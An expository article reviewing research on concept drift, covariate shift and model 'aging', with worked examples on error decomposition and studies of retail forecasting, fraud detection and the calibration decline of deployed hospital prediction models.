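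The study's results suggest that the relation between inputs and target may have changed. The researchers refitted a ridge regression for patient waiting times on a moving three-month window and found that the contributions of some inputs changed sign. Depending on the training date, a patient's gender could raise the predicted wait, lower it or make no difference. Small samples and correlated inputs can also make coefficients unstable, so the sign changes don't prove concept drift, but they give little reason to think the relation stayed fixed.

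*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) uses a more direct check on a fraud dataset. One takes an old-versus-new classifier, like the one Oda tested, and adds the ground-truth labels to its inputs. If P(Y|X) is the same in both periods, the labels contain no further information about when a case occurred:

P(period | X, Y) = P(period | X)

In that case, the labels should not help the classifier, and in this dataset they didn't, although at least one input had shifted substantially in every later window. A separate model trained to predict fraud also showed no significant drop in performance. A test like this can miss a small change, but applying it to the 32 aging datasets would have given the claim about drift some direct support.

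The opposite mistake is also common. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026) treats a general decline in performance over time as confirmation of concept drift. But covariate shift and the kind of dependence over time described next can also cause a decline.

### A model can get worse without a lasting change

If every test case is drawn independently from a distribution that never changes, a frozen model has the same expected loss at every age. The ratio of its measured error to its error at training will vary by chance, and the average ratio may be slightly above 1 because an unusually low error at training makes the ratio large. Neither effect grows with age, so an upward trend requires either a change in the distribution or dependence between cases that are close together in time.

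Dependence alone can produce quite a large effect. Suppose waiting times at a clinic equal a hidden level plus random noise. The level might depend on how many staff are off sick, which the model's inputs don't record. The level is stationary, meaning that it always varies around the same average by the same typical amount. Both the level and the noise have a variance of 1.

A model trained today learns today's level, L₀, and keeps predicting it. If the level at age d is L_d, the expected squared error is

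E[(L_d + noise − L₀)²] = 1 + E[(L_d − L₀)²] = 1 + 2(1 − r)

Here r is the level's autocorrelation, the correlation between its values at two dates that far apart. The error is 1 at age zero, so the formula also gives the relative error. The error is 2 when r has fallen to 0.5 and 3 when r reaches 0. If r shrinks by 10% every month, the error doubles in six to seven months, reaches about 2.4 after a year, and then levels off towards 3.

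This is consistent with the rule about independent cases. Just after training, the model has an advantage because the level is still almost the same as the one it learned. The model gradually loses that advantage, and this loss looks like aging.

The example can also reproduce two of the study's other patterns. If the level is normally distributed, and each test period is long enough to average out the noise but too short for the level to move much, the middle half of runs have relative errors between 1.1 and 2.3 when r is 0.5. When r is 0, the range is 1.2 to 3.6. The relative errors vary more as the model ages, although the process is no more variable than before.

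For a seasonal level, r falls to −1 after six months and returns to 1 after twelve. The relative error climbs to 5 and drops back to 1, as in the annual waves that Vela and colleagues observed. The abrupt pattern is harder to explain this way, especially when it follows a full year of good performance. A steady trend, or inputs outside the range the neural network learned from, seems a more likely cause. These explanations are guesses without the underlying data, but they show that the patterns don't require a new kind of cause.

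### Is a wandering level concept drift?

If we average over all the ways the hidden level could have developed, the distribution of waiting times is the same on every date, so in that sense there is no concept drift. But the clinic experiences only one history, in which patients with the same recorded details wait longer in some months than in others. The hidden level plays the same role here as the unrecorded mortgage rate in the earlier example.

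Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, give a more extreme example. The inputs always have the same distribution, and a linear rule determines the right answer, but a new random rule replaces the old one every N steps. The stream is stationary because the rules all come from the same distribution, but a model trained on one rule would be useless after the next replacement.

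In another example from Hinder and colleagues, a value switches between −1 and 1 exactly once, at a random time. When both starting values are equally likely, the process is stationary, yet a standard change detector located the switch to within two observations. They conclude that drift in dependent data is a property of the single history observed, and suggest looking for *unexpected* changes, which a model can't handle without retraining.

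Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, also require a change to be unforeseeable before they call it concept drift, so warmer weather every summer doesn't count. They allow for dependence over time within a fixed concept, which fits the wandering level. But they also equate concept drift with non-stationarity, which the example of the changing rules shows is too simple. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) argues that any stream with concept drift also has dependence over time, which makes drift and dependence hard to separate.

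Read most generously, the aging study is therefore right that a model can degrade while the long-run distribution stays the same. This matters in practice because someone who checks only for lasting changes may miss the degradation. But the degradation still comes from a difference between conditions at training and conditions now, since time alone does not degrade a frozen model.

Some later authors use the term "aging" without claiming that it is separate from drift. For instance, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses "AI aging" for a decline caused by shifts in the data distribution.

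### Some models are more sensitive than others

The claim that survives is that models can differ greatly in their sensitivity to the same change. Even the clinic example shows this. One model keeps predicting the level it learned. A second knows how quickly old information loses its value, and multiplies the learned level by r. A third always predicts the long-run average and ignores recent conditions altogether. Their expected squared errors are 1 + 2(1 − r), 2 − r² and 2:

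| Autocorrelation r | Keeps the learned level | Multiplies it by r | Predicts the long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (just trained) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 (six months later, seasonal level) | 5 | 1 | 2 |

All three models face the same data, but an aging chart would show severe degradation for the first and none for the third, whose relative error is always 1 because it was poor from the start. Until r falls below 0.5, the "aging" first model is still more accurate than the third. Relative error is therefore a bad guide to which model to deploy unless one also looks at the actual error.

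In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) found similar trade-offs in real data. They trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on later periods. One task was to classify the sex of American high-school seniors from 37,921 yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. A large convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image, lost 13.7 percentage points of accuracy on later years. A small multilayer perceptron, a simpler neural network whose design does not account for image structure, lost 7.1 points.

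Accuracy fell from about 93% to 79% for the convolutional network and from about 69% to 62% for the simpler one. The convolutional network was still far more accurate on average, though its lead shrank as the gap in years grew. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that it learned sharper details, such as those around the eyes, which were more specific to the period.

In their other tasks, this depended on the data. When predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, the models that read words in order fitted the training period best and then declined the most. When sorting scientific abstracts by subject, all the main model families started at nearly the same level and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. Model type may not fully explain the differences, because the study did not match the models for size, and the smallest portrait models of several types declined less than their larger versions. Holzinger and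 Colletti attribute the losses to changes in the data, which affect some models more than others.

### The Padua thesis

The closest thing to a replication is a master's thesis from the University of Padua, *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift* (Víquez Segura, 2023). Víquez Segura adapted the aging test to weekly US avocado sales and daily demand for New York taxis. Unlike Vela and colleagues, he stated his thresholds. A model had a good initial fit if its average percentage error was below 10% on test data from just after the training period, and he counted a later error above 15% as degradation.

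He ran 3,000 simulations per model type for avocados and 1,500 for taxis, each with about a year of training data. The models included LightGBM, which builds trees much as XGBoost does, and elastic net, a linear model similar to ridge regression.

| Data and model | Good initial fit | Later predictions above the 15% threshold | Models counted as degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados, LightGBM | 2,684 of 3,000 | 11.7% | 91.4% |
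| Avocados, elastic net | 2,423 of 3,000 | 14.6% | 100% |
| Avocados, random forest | 2,675 of 3,000 | 11.4% | 93.2% |
| Avocados, neural network | 2,045 of 3,000 | 16.0% | 99.4% |
| Taxis, LightGBM | 1,129 of 1,500 | 22.9% | 100% |
| Taxis, elastic net | 170 of 1,500 | 48.5% | 100% |
| Taxis, random forest | 1,007 of 1,500 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Taxis, neural network | 0 of 1,500 | – | – |

The last two columns show that nearly every model counts as degraded, yet most predictions stayed below the threshold. A count of models with at least a few bad predictions will usually be high. If each weekly prediction had an independent 12% chance of exceeding the threshold, 95% of models would exceed it at least once in 24 weeks, even if they never got worse.

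The two columns are also hard to reconcile. Each avocado model had a 24-week production period, so a rate of 14.6% should give an elastic net an average of 3.5 bad predictions, but Víquez Segura reports that every elastic net had more than nine. Either the models made more predictions than the description implies, or one of the figures is wrong. The 91.4% for LightGBM resembles the original study's 91% only by coincidence, since it is a share of individual trained models, while the original figure is a share of model-dataset pairs.

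The curves of error against age are more informative. On the avocado data, the elastic net's median error stayed below 10% for about 40 weeks and then rose towards 20%, while the neural network's error changed little. On the taxi data, LightGBM was fairly accurate for the first year, then suddenly became much more erratic, whereas the elastic net declined gradually. These differences support the finding that models age differently on the same data, but not the idea that aging has a cause separate from drift. The taxi data also included the collapse in demand during the COVID-19 pandemic.

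Víquez Segura also tried to estimate the errors without ground-truth labels. For taxis, his method flagged 92–99% of the bad predictions but also about two thirds of the acceptable ones. For avocados, it flagged only 12–22% of the bad predictions, with far fewer false alarms.

### Does a younger model do better?

Víquez Segura got mixed results from retraining, which should reliably help if a model's age is itself the problem. He retrained his models twice, at 12-week intervals for the avocado data and 90-day intervals for the taxi data. The elastic net improved on the avocado data but got worse on the taxi data, and the avocado random forests had their highest median error after the second retraining. However, he tested each retrained model on a later period than the previous model, so differences in how hard the periods were to predict could have hidden or exaggerated the benefit of retraining.

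A fair test compares an old and a new model on the same cases. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) does this for clinical models. It uses AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a model trained Δ years before the target year, the aging effect is the average over target years of

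(AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

If a new model has an AUC of 0.80 and an old one 0.74, the old model has lost 0.06 of the new model's 0.30 advantage over guessing, or 20%. Both models are tested on data from the same year, so a year that is harder for both doesn't automatically count as aging. The relative error in the 2022 study doesn't include this comparison.

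Results from retail forecasting also count against any general rule that models need frequent retraining. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten types of model on over 43,000 product series, covering daily sales from Walmart stores and weekly sales from online sellers, with schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none. Less frequent retraining kept the forecasts about as accurate and used less computing time. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), reached a similar conclusion, though forecasts of a range of outcomes needed somewhat more frequent retraining than single-number forecasts.

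The clinic example suggests a reason. Forecasting models usually receive recent sales as inputs, so they can follow a changing level without retraining. If the clinic's model received the current level as an input, its expected squared error would be 1 at every age. These results don't refute the aging study, which covered other tasks and used a different method to select models.

Some newer systems can age in a more literal sense. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) studies AI agents that keep a memory across sessions. Their model weights are frozen, but their memory changes as they compress old information and revise what they have stored. Such an agent could get worse at exactly the same tasks because the system as a whole has changed since deployment.

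## How much of a measured loss comes from concept drift?

A lender with ground-truth labels from two periods can split a rise in its model's error into the effect of a different mix of applicants and the effect of changed repayment behaviour. The size of each effect depends on which one the lender calculates first. The split doesn't show how much of the rise retraining could remove, so the lender has to compare the old model with a newly trained one to find out.

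### Dividing a rise in error

Groups A and B again make up 80% and 20% of applicants, with error rates of 5% and 25%. This time two things happen together: the shares move to 50/50, and the model's error on group A rises to 10%. The total error goes from 9% to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25% = 17.5%

which is a rise of 8.5 percentage points. Write w and e for a group's share and error rate before the change, and w′ and e′ for the same quantities afterwards. Summing over the groups,

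change in total error = Σ (w′ − w) e + Σ w′ (e′ − e)

The first sum, −0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 25%, is 6 points and gives the effect of the new shares at the old error rates. The second, 0.5 × 5%, is 2.5 points and gives the effect of the new error rates at the new shares.

The lender could equally well change the error rates first. The higher error on group A then adds 0.8 × 5%, or 4 points, at the old shares, which leaves 4.5 points for the change in shares. The two versions differ by 1.5 points because group A's error rose while its share fell.

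Neither order is the correct one. The 4 points are the rise the lender would have seen if the mix of applicants had stayed the same. The 2.5 points are how much smaller the rise would be with today's mix of applicants if the model were still as accurate on group A as it used to be. Averaging the two orders attributes 5.25 points to the shares and 3.25 to the error rates, but the range is more informative. Changed error rates account for 29–47% of the rise.

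That part can include covariate shift within a group as well as concept drift. Suppose group A consists of homeowners, with an error rate of 3%, and renters, with 13%. If the share of renters rose from 20% to 70%, group A's error could have doubled from 5% to 10% through covariate shift alone. The identity isolates the effect of concept drift only if everyone in a group has the same inputs, or if the mix within each group stays the same. A frozen model makes identical predictions for identical inputs in both periods, so its expected loss on them can change only if P(Y|X) has changed.

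Even then, a result of zero doesn't rule out concept drift. If the error rises by 5 points for half of the applicants and falls by 5 points for the other half, the second sum is zero even though P(Y|X) has changed for everyone.

### Inputs that occur in only one period

With many inputs, hardly any two applicants are identical, and some kinds of applicant appear in only one period. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two periods only on inputs that are reasonably common in both. Write r₀(x) and r₁(x) for the model's expected loss on cases with inputs x in the old and the new period, and p₀(x) and p₁(x) for how common those inputs are. The method uses an artificial "shared" distribution S, in which inputs x have a weight proportional to

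p₀(x) p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x))

This is zero for any input that is missing from one of the periods. The change in loss then has three parts:

(E_S[r₀] − E₀[r₀]) + E_S[r₁ − r₀] + (E₁[r₁] − E_S[r₁])

The middle part is the effect of concept drift on the shared inputs. The other two parts are the effects of the change in P(X), first from the old inputs to the shared ones and then from the shared inputs to the new ones.

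In the example with two groups, the shared distribution is about 68% group A and 32% group B. The three parts are about 2.3, 3.4 and 2.7 points, which add up to 8.5 before rounding. Concept drift accounts for 3.4 points, between the 2.5 and 4 that the simpler method gives depending on the order. The result still depends on a choice, because a different shared distribution would give a different figure. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and found that their qualitative conclusions didn't depend much on the choice. They also concede that the split between the two P(X) parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

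Now suppose that groups A and B stay as they were, but the lender begins to accept applicants over 70. They soon make up a fifth of the total, and the model is wrong about 40% of them. The total error rises from 9% to 15.2%, and all 6.2 points fall into the third part, the effect of new inputs. That is the only sensible place for those points, although nobody can know whether people over 70 would have repaid differently a year earlier.

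An analyst can estimate the parts by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the two samples are the same size, each old case is weighted by its estimated probability of being new, and each new case by its estimated probability of being old. Cases the classifier assigns to one period with certainty get no weight. The weighted average losses in the old and new samples then estimate E_S[r₀] and E_S[r₁]. This requires labels from both periods, but it can work with too few new labels to train a replacement model.

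Cai and colleagues tested the method on 2018 census data, where the task was to predict whether someone had a job. They trained a model on data from West Virginia, without education as an input, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X), as it should when an important input is missing. After they added education to the inputs, a new model trained only on West Virginia data was 70% accurate in Maryland.

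They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Most of the loss fell into the third part, which suggested that the model needed data on older people, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a milder version, the training data included a few older people. More of the loss then fell into the first part, and giving the older cases more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Both examples compare different populations, but the same calculation applies to changes over time.

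A further experiment shows that the share of a loss due to concept drift depends on how the inputs are represented. The team trained two neural networks to recognise land use in satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. They applied the method to the features each network had learned rather than to the raw images. For the ordinary network, most of the loss came from a change in the distribution of the features. The other network had learned features that made old and new images hard to tell apart. It did no better on the new images, but most of its loss came from a changed relation between features and labels, even though the images and labels were the same for both networks.

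### Finding the inputs behind a change in loss

TRIPODD, which compares between two windows how much each input contributes to reducing the loss, can help locate the problem. Panda and colleagues include a small test case with three yes-or-no inputs. At first, the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is "yes", or if x₃ is. After the change, the right answer is "yes" if x₁ or x₃ is, so x₂ no longer matters.

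If all combinations are equally common and the model has learned the first rule perfectly, its error rises from 0% to 25% when the rule changes. TRIPODD measures the contribution of x₂ by replacing it with zero, which here means "no". This raises the error from 0% to 25% before the change but lowers it from 25% to 0% afterwards, because the model's predictions then match the new rule. The contribution of x₂ therefore falls from +25 to −25 percentage points.

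TRIPODD repeats this comparison for different subsets of the other inputs and keeps the largest difference. With many inputs, there are too many subsets to try, so it samples them. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, it pools the old and new cases, draws 100 pairs of samples from the pool and recalculates the difference for each pair. The threshold becomes stricter as the number of inputs grows, because testing more inputs makes a false alarm more likely.

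In the test case, TRIPODD identified the relevant inputs without error, while two methods that use only P(X) found none of them. The team also tested TRIPODD on real messages that readers had marked as interesting or not, first based on an interest in space and then on an interest in medicine. It picked out words related to space and medicine.

However, an input's contribution can also change because the mix of cases has changed. One of the synthetic datasets used to test TRIPODD contained only covariate shift, and TRIPODD detected every change in it, with some false alarms. The lender can therefore use TRIPODD to choose which inputs to investigate, but not to determine whether P(Y|X) has changed. Replacing an input with zero can also create combinations that never occur in reality, and a model may behave differently on those than on real applicants.

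### Comparing the old model with a new one

None of these methods shows whether a better model exists. For that, one can train a second model h′ on current data and test it alongside the old model h on the same current cases, which neither model saw in training:

R₁(h) − R₀(h) = [R₁(h′) − R₀(h)] + [R₁(h) − R₁(h′)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the task has become, judged by what a new model can achieve. The second estimates the old model's excess loss from being out of date. If the old model's error has risen from 10% to 25% and a new model's error is 20%, then 10 of the 15 percentage points come from a harder task and 5 from an outdated model.

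Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that the usual measures do not separate a model's failure to adapt from an increase in the difficulty of the data. Benchmarks for change over time typically report a model's accuracy on data from its training period and its average accuracy on later periods. A gap between the two would appear if later cases were noisier and no model could do well on them, but many readers treat it as a failure to adapt. A standard two-dimensional map of image features from the yearbook portraits shows male and female portraits well apart in 1955–1964 and increasingly mixed in later decades. Such maps can distort distances, so this one is only suggestive, but some of the accuracy loss in Holzinger and Colletti's models on later portraits may have been unavoidable.

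The paper's basic measure is the accuracy of an old model divided by the accuracy of one trained on the target period. In the example above, it is 75/80, or about 0.94. If the new model had reached 90%, the ratio would be 0.83, even with the old model still at 75%. The paper sets the ratio to 1 whenever the old model does better than the new one.

This ratio is an improvement on the usual gap, but it makes bad models look better than they are when random guessing scores well. On a balanced two-class task, for example, a coin toss scores about 0.5 on average. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* avoids this problem by subtracting the score for guessing before taking the ratio.

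Two further measures express these comparisons as lengths of time. The "stability horizon" is how long the ratio stays above a chosen threshold, and the "drift horizon" is how long changes in accuracy take to accumulate past a limit. The drift horizon again compares the old model with its own earlier accuracy, so it mixes the effects of a harder task with those of an outdated model. It also counts improvements in accuracy as drift.

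For a model updated yearly on satellite images, Iovine and colleagues report an average stability horizon of 5.1 years and an average drift horizon of 6.4 years. The threshold for stability was only 60% of the new model's accuracy, which few users would accept. The average drift horizon is even less informative, because in eight of the ten training years the model never crossed the limit during the six years of testing, and the paper counts each of those years as a horizon of 7 years.

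The new model is itself only an approximation of the best attainable one. If it has few labels to learn from, it may do badly, and the lender would then blame the task for what is really a shortage of data. The comparison also leaves the cause open. Four of the earlier examples show how far the two methods can diverge:

| What happens | Rise in error | Part due to changed P(Y∣X) | Part that a new model could remove |
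|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of groups A and B goes from 80/20 to 50/50 | 6 points | 0 | Depends on the best attainable error for each group |
| The model predicts "yes", and the share who repay falls from 90% to 60% | 30 points | 30 | 0 |
| The same, but the share falls to 20% | 70 points | 70 | 60 |
| A linear model learns a rule for negative x₁ and then meets only positive x₁ | 100 points | 0 | 100 |

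### A fraud detector that retraining barely helped

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, the fraud study that found no detectable concept drift, also compares old and new models. It trained one detector on the first 60% of a set of card transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. It then trained a new detector on each window and tested all five detectors on every window.

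The original detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. The newer detectors declined too, and F1 fell by 24–30% across all five. The best detector in the last window scored 0.22, so retraining would have recovered only about 0.02 of the 0.07 that the original had lost. That detector came from the third window, although the newest came from the fourth.

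Most of the decline seems at first to come from the task getting harder. The drop in the fraud rate can explain only a little of it, though F1 tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer, even if the detector is as good as ever. For example, a detector that catches 30% of frauds and wrongly flags 4% of honest transactions has an F1 of 0.27 at the first window's fraud rate of 4.32% and 0.26 at the last window's rate of 3.75%.

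The type of detector matters more. These were isolation forests, which learn which transactions are unusual from the inputs alone, without fraud labels. Retraining one updates what it treats as unusual, but it still can't learn what fraud now looks like. The study also trained a random forest on fraud labels, and it scored slightly higher than in the training period on three of the four windows and barely lower on the other. It was scored with a different metric, which doesn't depend on the fraud rate, so the two results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that the task became harder for isolation forests, and not necessarily for every kind of model.

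The evidence against concept drift is also weaker than it appears. It rests mainly on the old-versus-new classifier, whose accuracy of 68–70% did not improve significantly when the fraud labels were added. But only 3–4% of the transactions were fraudulent, so even if the labels had let the classifier place every fraudulent transaction in the correct period, its accuracy would have risen by only about one percentage point. The test could therefore have missed a large change in the nature of fraud.

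### Does concept drift do more harm in real data?

Many researchers assume that concept drift is a more serious problem than covariate shift. In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on real data by changing P(X) and P(Y|X) separately.

Some of the same researchers had created concept drift by switching labels in the 2022 experiments on decision boundaries and loss. The new paper warns that such switches can be unrealistic. Instead, the team used drift detectors to cut a stream of real data into batches, and shuffled each batch to remove any remaining drift within it. They then trained a random forest to predict the label from both the inputs and the batch number. With this model they could give the inputs from one batch the labels they would probably have had in another. Three batches, for example, produce nine combinations of inputs and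 labelling rule.

The real datasets covered card fraud, electricity prices, internet traffic, forest cover and Nebraska weather. The natural change in P(Y|X) was too weak to use for fraud and internet traffic, so the team switched labels in those datasets. They also switched labels in some tests on the other three. They used five synthetic datasets for comparison.

The team trained five kinds of model on 400 cases at a time and tested each on 200 cases with no drift, 200 with concept drift and 200 with covariate shift. They repeated this 500 times per stream and counted how often the model did worse with drift than without. If drift made no difference, the model would do worse about half the time.

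Concept drift and covariate shift both made a decline significantly more likely for every type of model. The effect was strong on the synthetic data, and stronger for concept drift than for covariate shift. It was much weaker on the real data, where covariate shift was slightly more likely than concept drift to cause a decline for every type except support vector machines. On the three datasets without switched labels, this was true of all five types.

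*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026), a later paper on drift detectors, summarises the result as a loss that "only marginally increases" on the real datasets. That goes a little beyond the experiment, which measured how often performance fell, not by how much. A model that gets one point worse in every run would score higher on this measure than one that gets 30 points worse in 60% of runs.

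But how often performance falls gives some indication of how much it falls, because small declines are hard to detect with 200 cases. If a model is about 80% accurate, the difference between two such tests varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A true decline of 2 points would then show up in roughly 70% of runs, and a decline of 10 points in nearly all of them. The weak effects on real data are therefore compatible with small declines, though the paper would have been more useful if it had reported the size of the declines directly.

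Another of its experiments supports the same conclusion. It added 200 cases from a different batch to the 400 training cases. On the synthetic data, cases with a different labelling rule usually made the model worse. On the three real datasets without switched labels, the extra cases improved the model more often than not, even when their labels followed a different rule, because the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from slightly outdated labels.

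The method may understate natural concept drift. A random forest smooths over details it can't learn, so it would miss a subtle difference between two batches, or one that affects few cases. A training set of only 400 cases also covers few kinds of input, which probably makes these models more vulnerable to covariate shift than most deployed models.

### Why another study found the opposite

Liu, Wang and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They used the method of Cai and colleagues to divide losses of accuracy on five datasets about traffic accidents, taxi journeys, and Americans' incomes, house moves and health insurance. In most cases where a model lost more than 8 percentage points, they attributed most of the loss to changes in P(Y|X).

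The paper gives two figures for "most cases", 80% in its introduction and 87.2% in its results. It also gives 169 as both the total number of comparisons in its main settings and the number with a loss above 8 points. Both can't be right, because one of the comparisons it describes has a loss of only 6.4 points. These inconsistencies don't seem to affect the general finding. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025), an expanded version of the paper, covers eight datasets and 172 comparisons and again finds that changes in P(Y|X) are the most common.

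However, nearly all of these comparisons are between places:

| Trained on | Tested on | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share attributed to P(Y∣X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| House moves, Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi journeys, New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Health insurance, Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accidents, California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
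| Health insurance, New York in 2010 | New York in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Only the last row shows a change over time, and the change in P(Y|X) accounts for less than one point of that row's 6.4-point loss. Liu and colleagues note that changes in P(X) were prominent only in their comparisons over time. Elsewhere, they had to create such a change by training mostly on younger people and testing mostly on older ones.

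This makes sense if missing inputs cause most of the differences in P(Y|X). Two places can differ in language, laws and living costs, none of which appear in the data, whereas one state changes more slowly. For example, the inputs to a model moved from California to Puerto Rico didn't include how well people spoke English, which may affect the incomes of educated people in jobs such as management and teaching. Adding this input reduced the loss from about 10 points to about 2. It made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

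The two studies also differ in what they measured:

| | Liu and colleagues | Hinder and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Mostly different states or cities | Different batches of the same stream |
| Where the changed P(Y∣X) came from | Real labels in both places | A random forest's imitation of each batch, sometimes with switched labels |
| Which cases count | Large losses of accuracy | Every run |
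| Result | Share of the loss due to P(Y∣X) | How often performance fell |

So the results don't contradict each other. A hospital that wants to use a model from another country should probably worry about changes in P(Y|X) first. For a lender whose model is aging in the same market, the study by Hinder and colleagues and the single comparison between 2010 and 2017 are more relevant. These are thin evidence, but they don't support the assumption that concept drift usually causes most of the loss.

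### Inferring concept drift from indirect signs

Some papers don't divide the loss by cause and instead infer concept drift from something easier to measure. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* plots the distribution of the target over time in 12 prediction tasks, such as whether a user will stay active on a website or how a racing driver will finish. It finds "clear evidence of temporal concept drift" in all but one of them, an advertising task that covers only a few weeks.

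This is correct under the broad definition of concept drift, but it does not show that P(Y|X) has changed. If a website attracted more casual users, its average activity would fall even if each kind of user behaved as before. The paper's experiments include a new model trained from scratch as each batch of data arrives, so comparing old and new models on the same later cases should take little extra work and would at least show whether the older models had excess loss.

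A failure of calibration isn't conclusive evidence of concept drift either. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects cyberattacks on industrial plants by learning normal behaviour without labels. It controls false alarms with conformal prediction, which sets the alarm threshold from the scores of past normal data. If only 1% of those scores exceeded the threshold, about 1% of the scores of future normal readings should exceed it too, as long as the readings come from the same distribution.

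If the rate rises to 5%, that guarantee has failed, but several causes are possible. The plant may be running at a load that was rare in the detector's data, a worn valve may have changed how pressure responds to flow, or some of the "normal" readings may come from an attack. Setting a new threshold from recent data would bring the rate back to 1% in all of these cases, so a successful recalibration doesn't identify the cause either. Koistinen and colleagues describe this part of their system as a way to monitor performance degradation as the environment drifts, which is a more modest and defensible aim than detecting concept drift.

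## What has been found in systems in live use?

Hospital prediction models have become less reliable in live use even when nobody modified them. Part of the decline came from changes in how hospitals record data rather than in their patients. Hosted language models, which run on a provider's servers, have also got worse because the software around them changed, even though users kept asking the same kinds of question.

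### Four hospital systems that nobody modified

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours. System B predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C helps specialists in outpatient clinics diagnose patients, and System D uses CT and MR scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Kopanitsa excluded any system that was retrained or had its alarm threshold changed during the study, so all four were frozen models.

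The study compares each system's validation results from before deployment with its first six months of use and with the period after that:

| System | AUC: validation → first 6 months → later | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
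| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

The slope and intercept come from fitting a line to the model's predictions on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the observed frequency = intercept + slope × log-odds of the predicted risk

A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If Kopanitsa estimated the intercept and slope together, then in System A's later period a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to a real risk of about 65%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%. A ward that escalates care above a fixed risk would therefore have been acting on inaccurate predictions, even though the system still ranked patients fairly well.

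In Systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened before discrimination did. In the first six months, their calibration slopes fell by 0.13, while their AUC fell by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error. Kopanitsa presents this as the general pattern. System D doesn't fit the pattern well, since its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, and it ended with the largest loss of AUC and the best slope of the four. The averages across systems didn't depend much on where the first phase ended. The average slope had fallen by 0.08 and the average AUC by 0.01 with a cut-off of three months, by 0.11 and 0.02 with six months, and by 0.14 and 0.03 with nine months.

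Guan and colleagues describe an earlier study with similar findings. Over nine years, the discrimination of seven models for acute kidney injury stayed stable while their calibration deteriorated.

Poor calibration also hints that P(Y|X) changed, because covariate shift alone would not affect the calibration of a model that predicted the right risk for every set of patient characteristics. But a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 at validation show only that the predictions were right on average at each level of risk, so a new mix of patients could also have caused the decline.

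### Missing inputs, late data and patient mix

Kopanitsa also looked for conditions that accompanied the loss of calibration. Some indicators came from the systems' logs, such as the share of expected inputs missing when the model ran and the delay before a measurement reached the model (data latency). Others described the patients. Kopanitsa regressed the calibration slope on these indicators, with one data point per system per month. A coefficient of −0.42 means that when an indicator was one standard deviation higher, the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower, other things equal.

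| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data latency | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Share of patients with the outcome | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Patient demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |

*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

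Missing inputs had the strongest association with calibration in three of the four systems. In Systems A and B, the gaps grew most in recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had yet to complete. Demographics had almost no association with calibration in any system. When Kopanitsa left out one system at a time, the operational indicators explained an additional 21–28% of the variation in pooled calibration slopes, and the patient indicators 5–7%.

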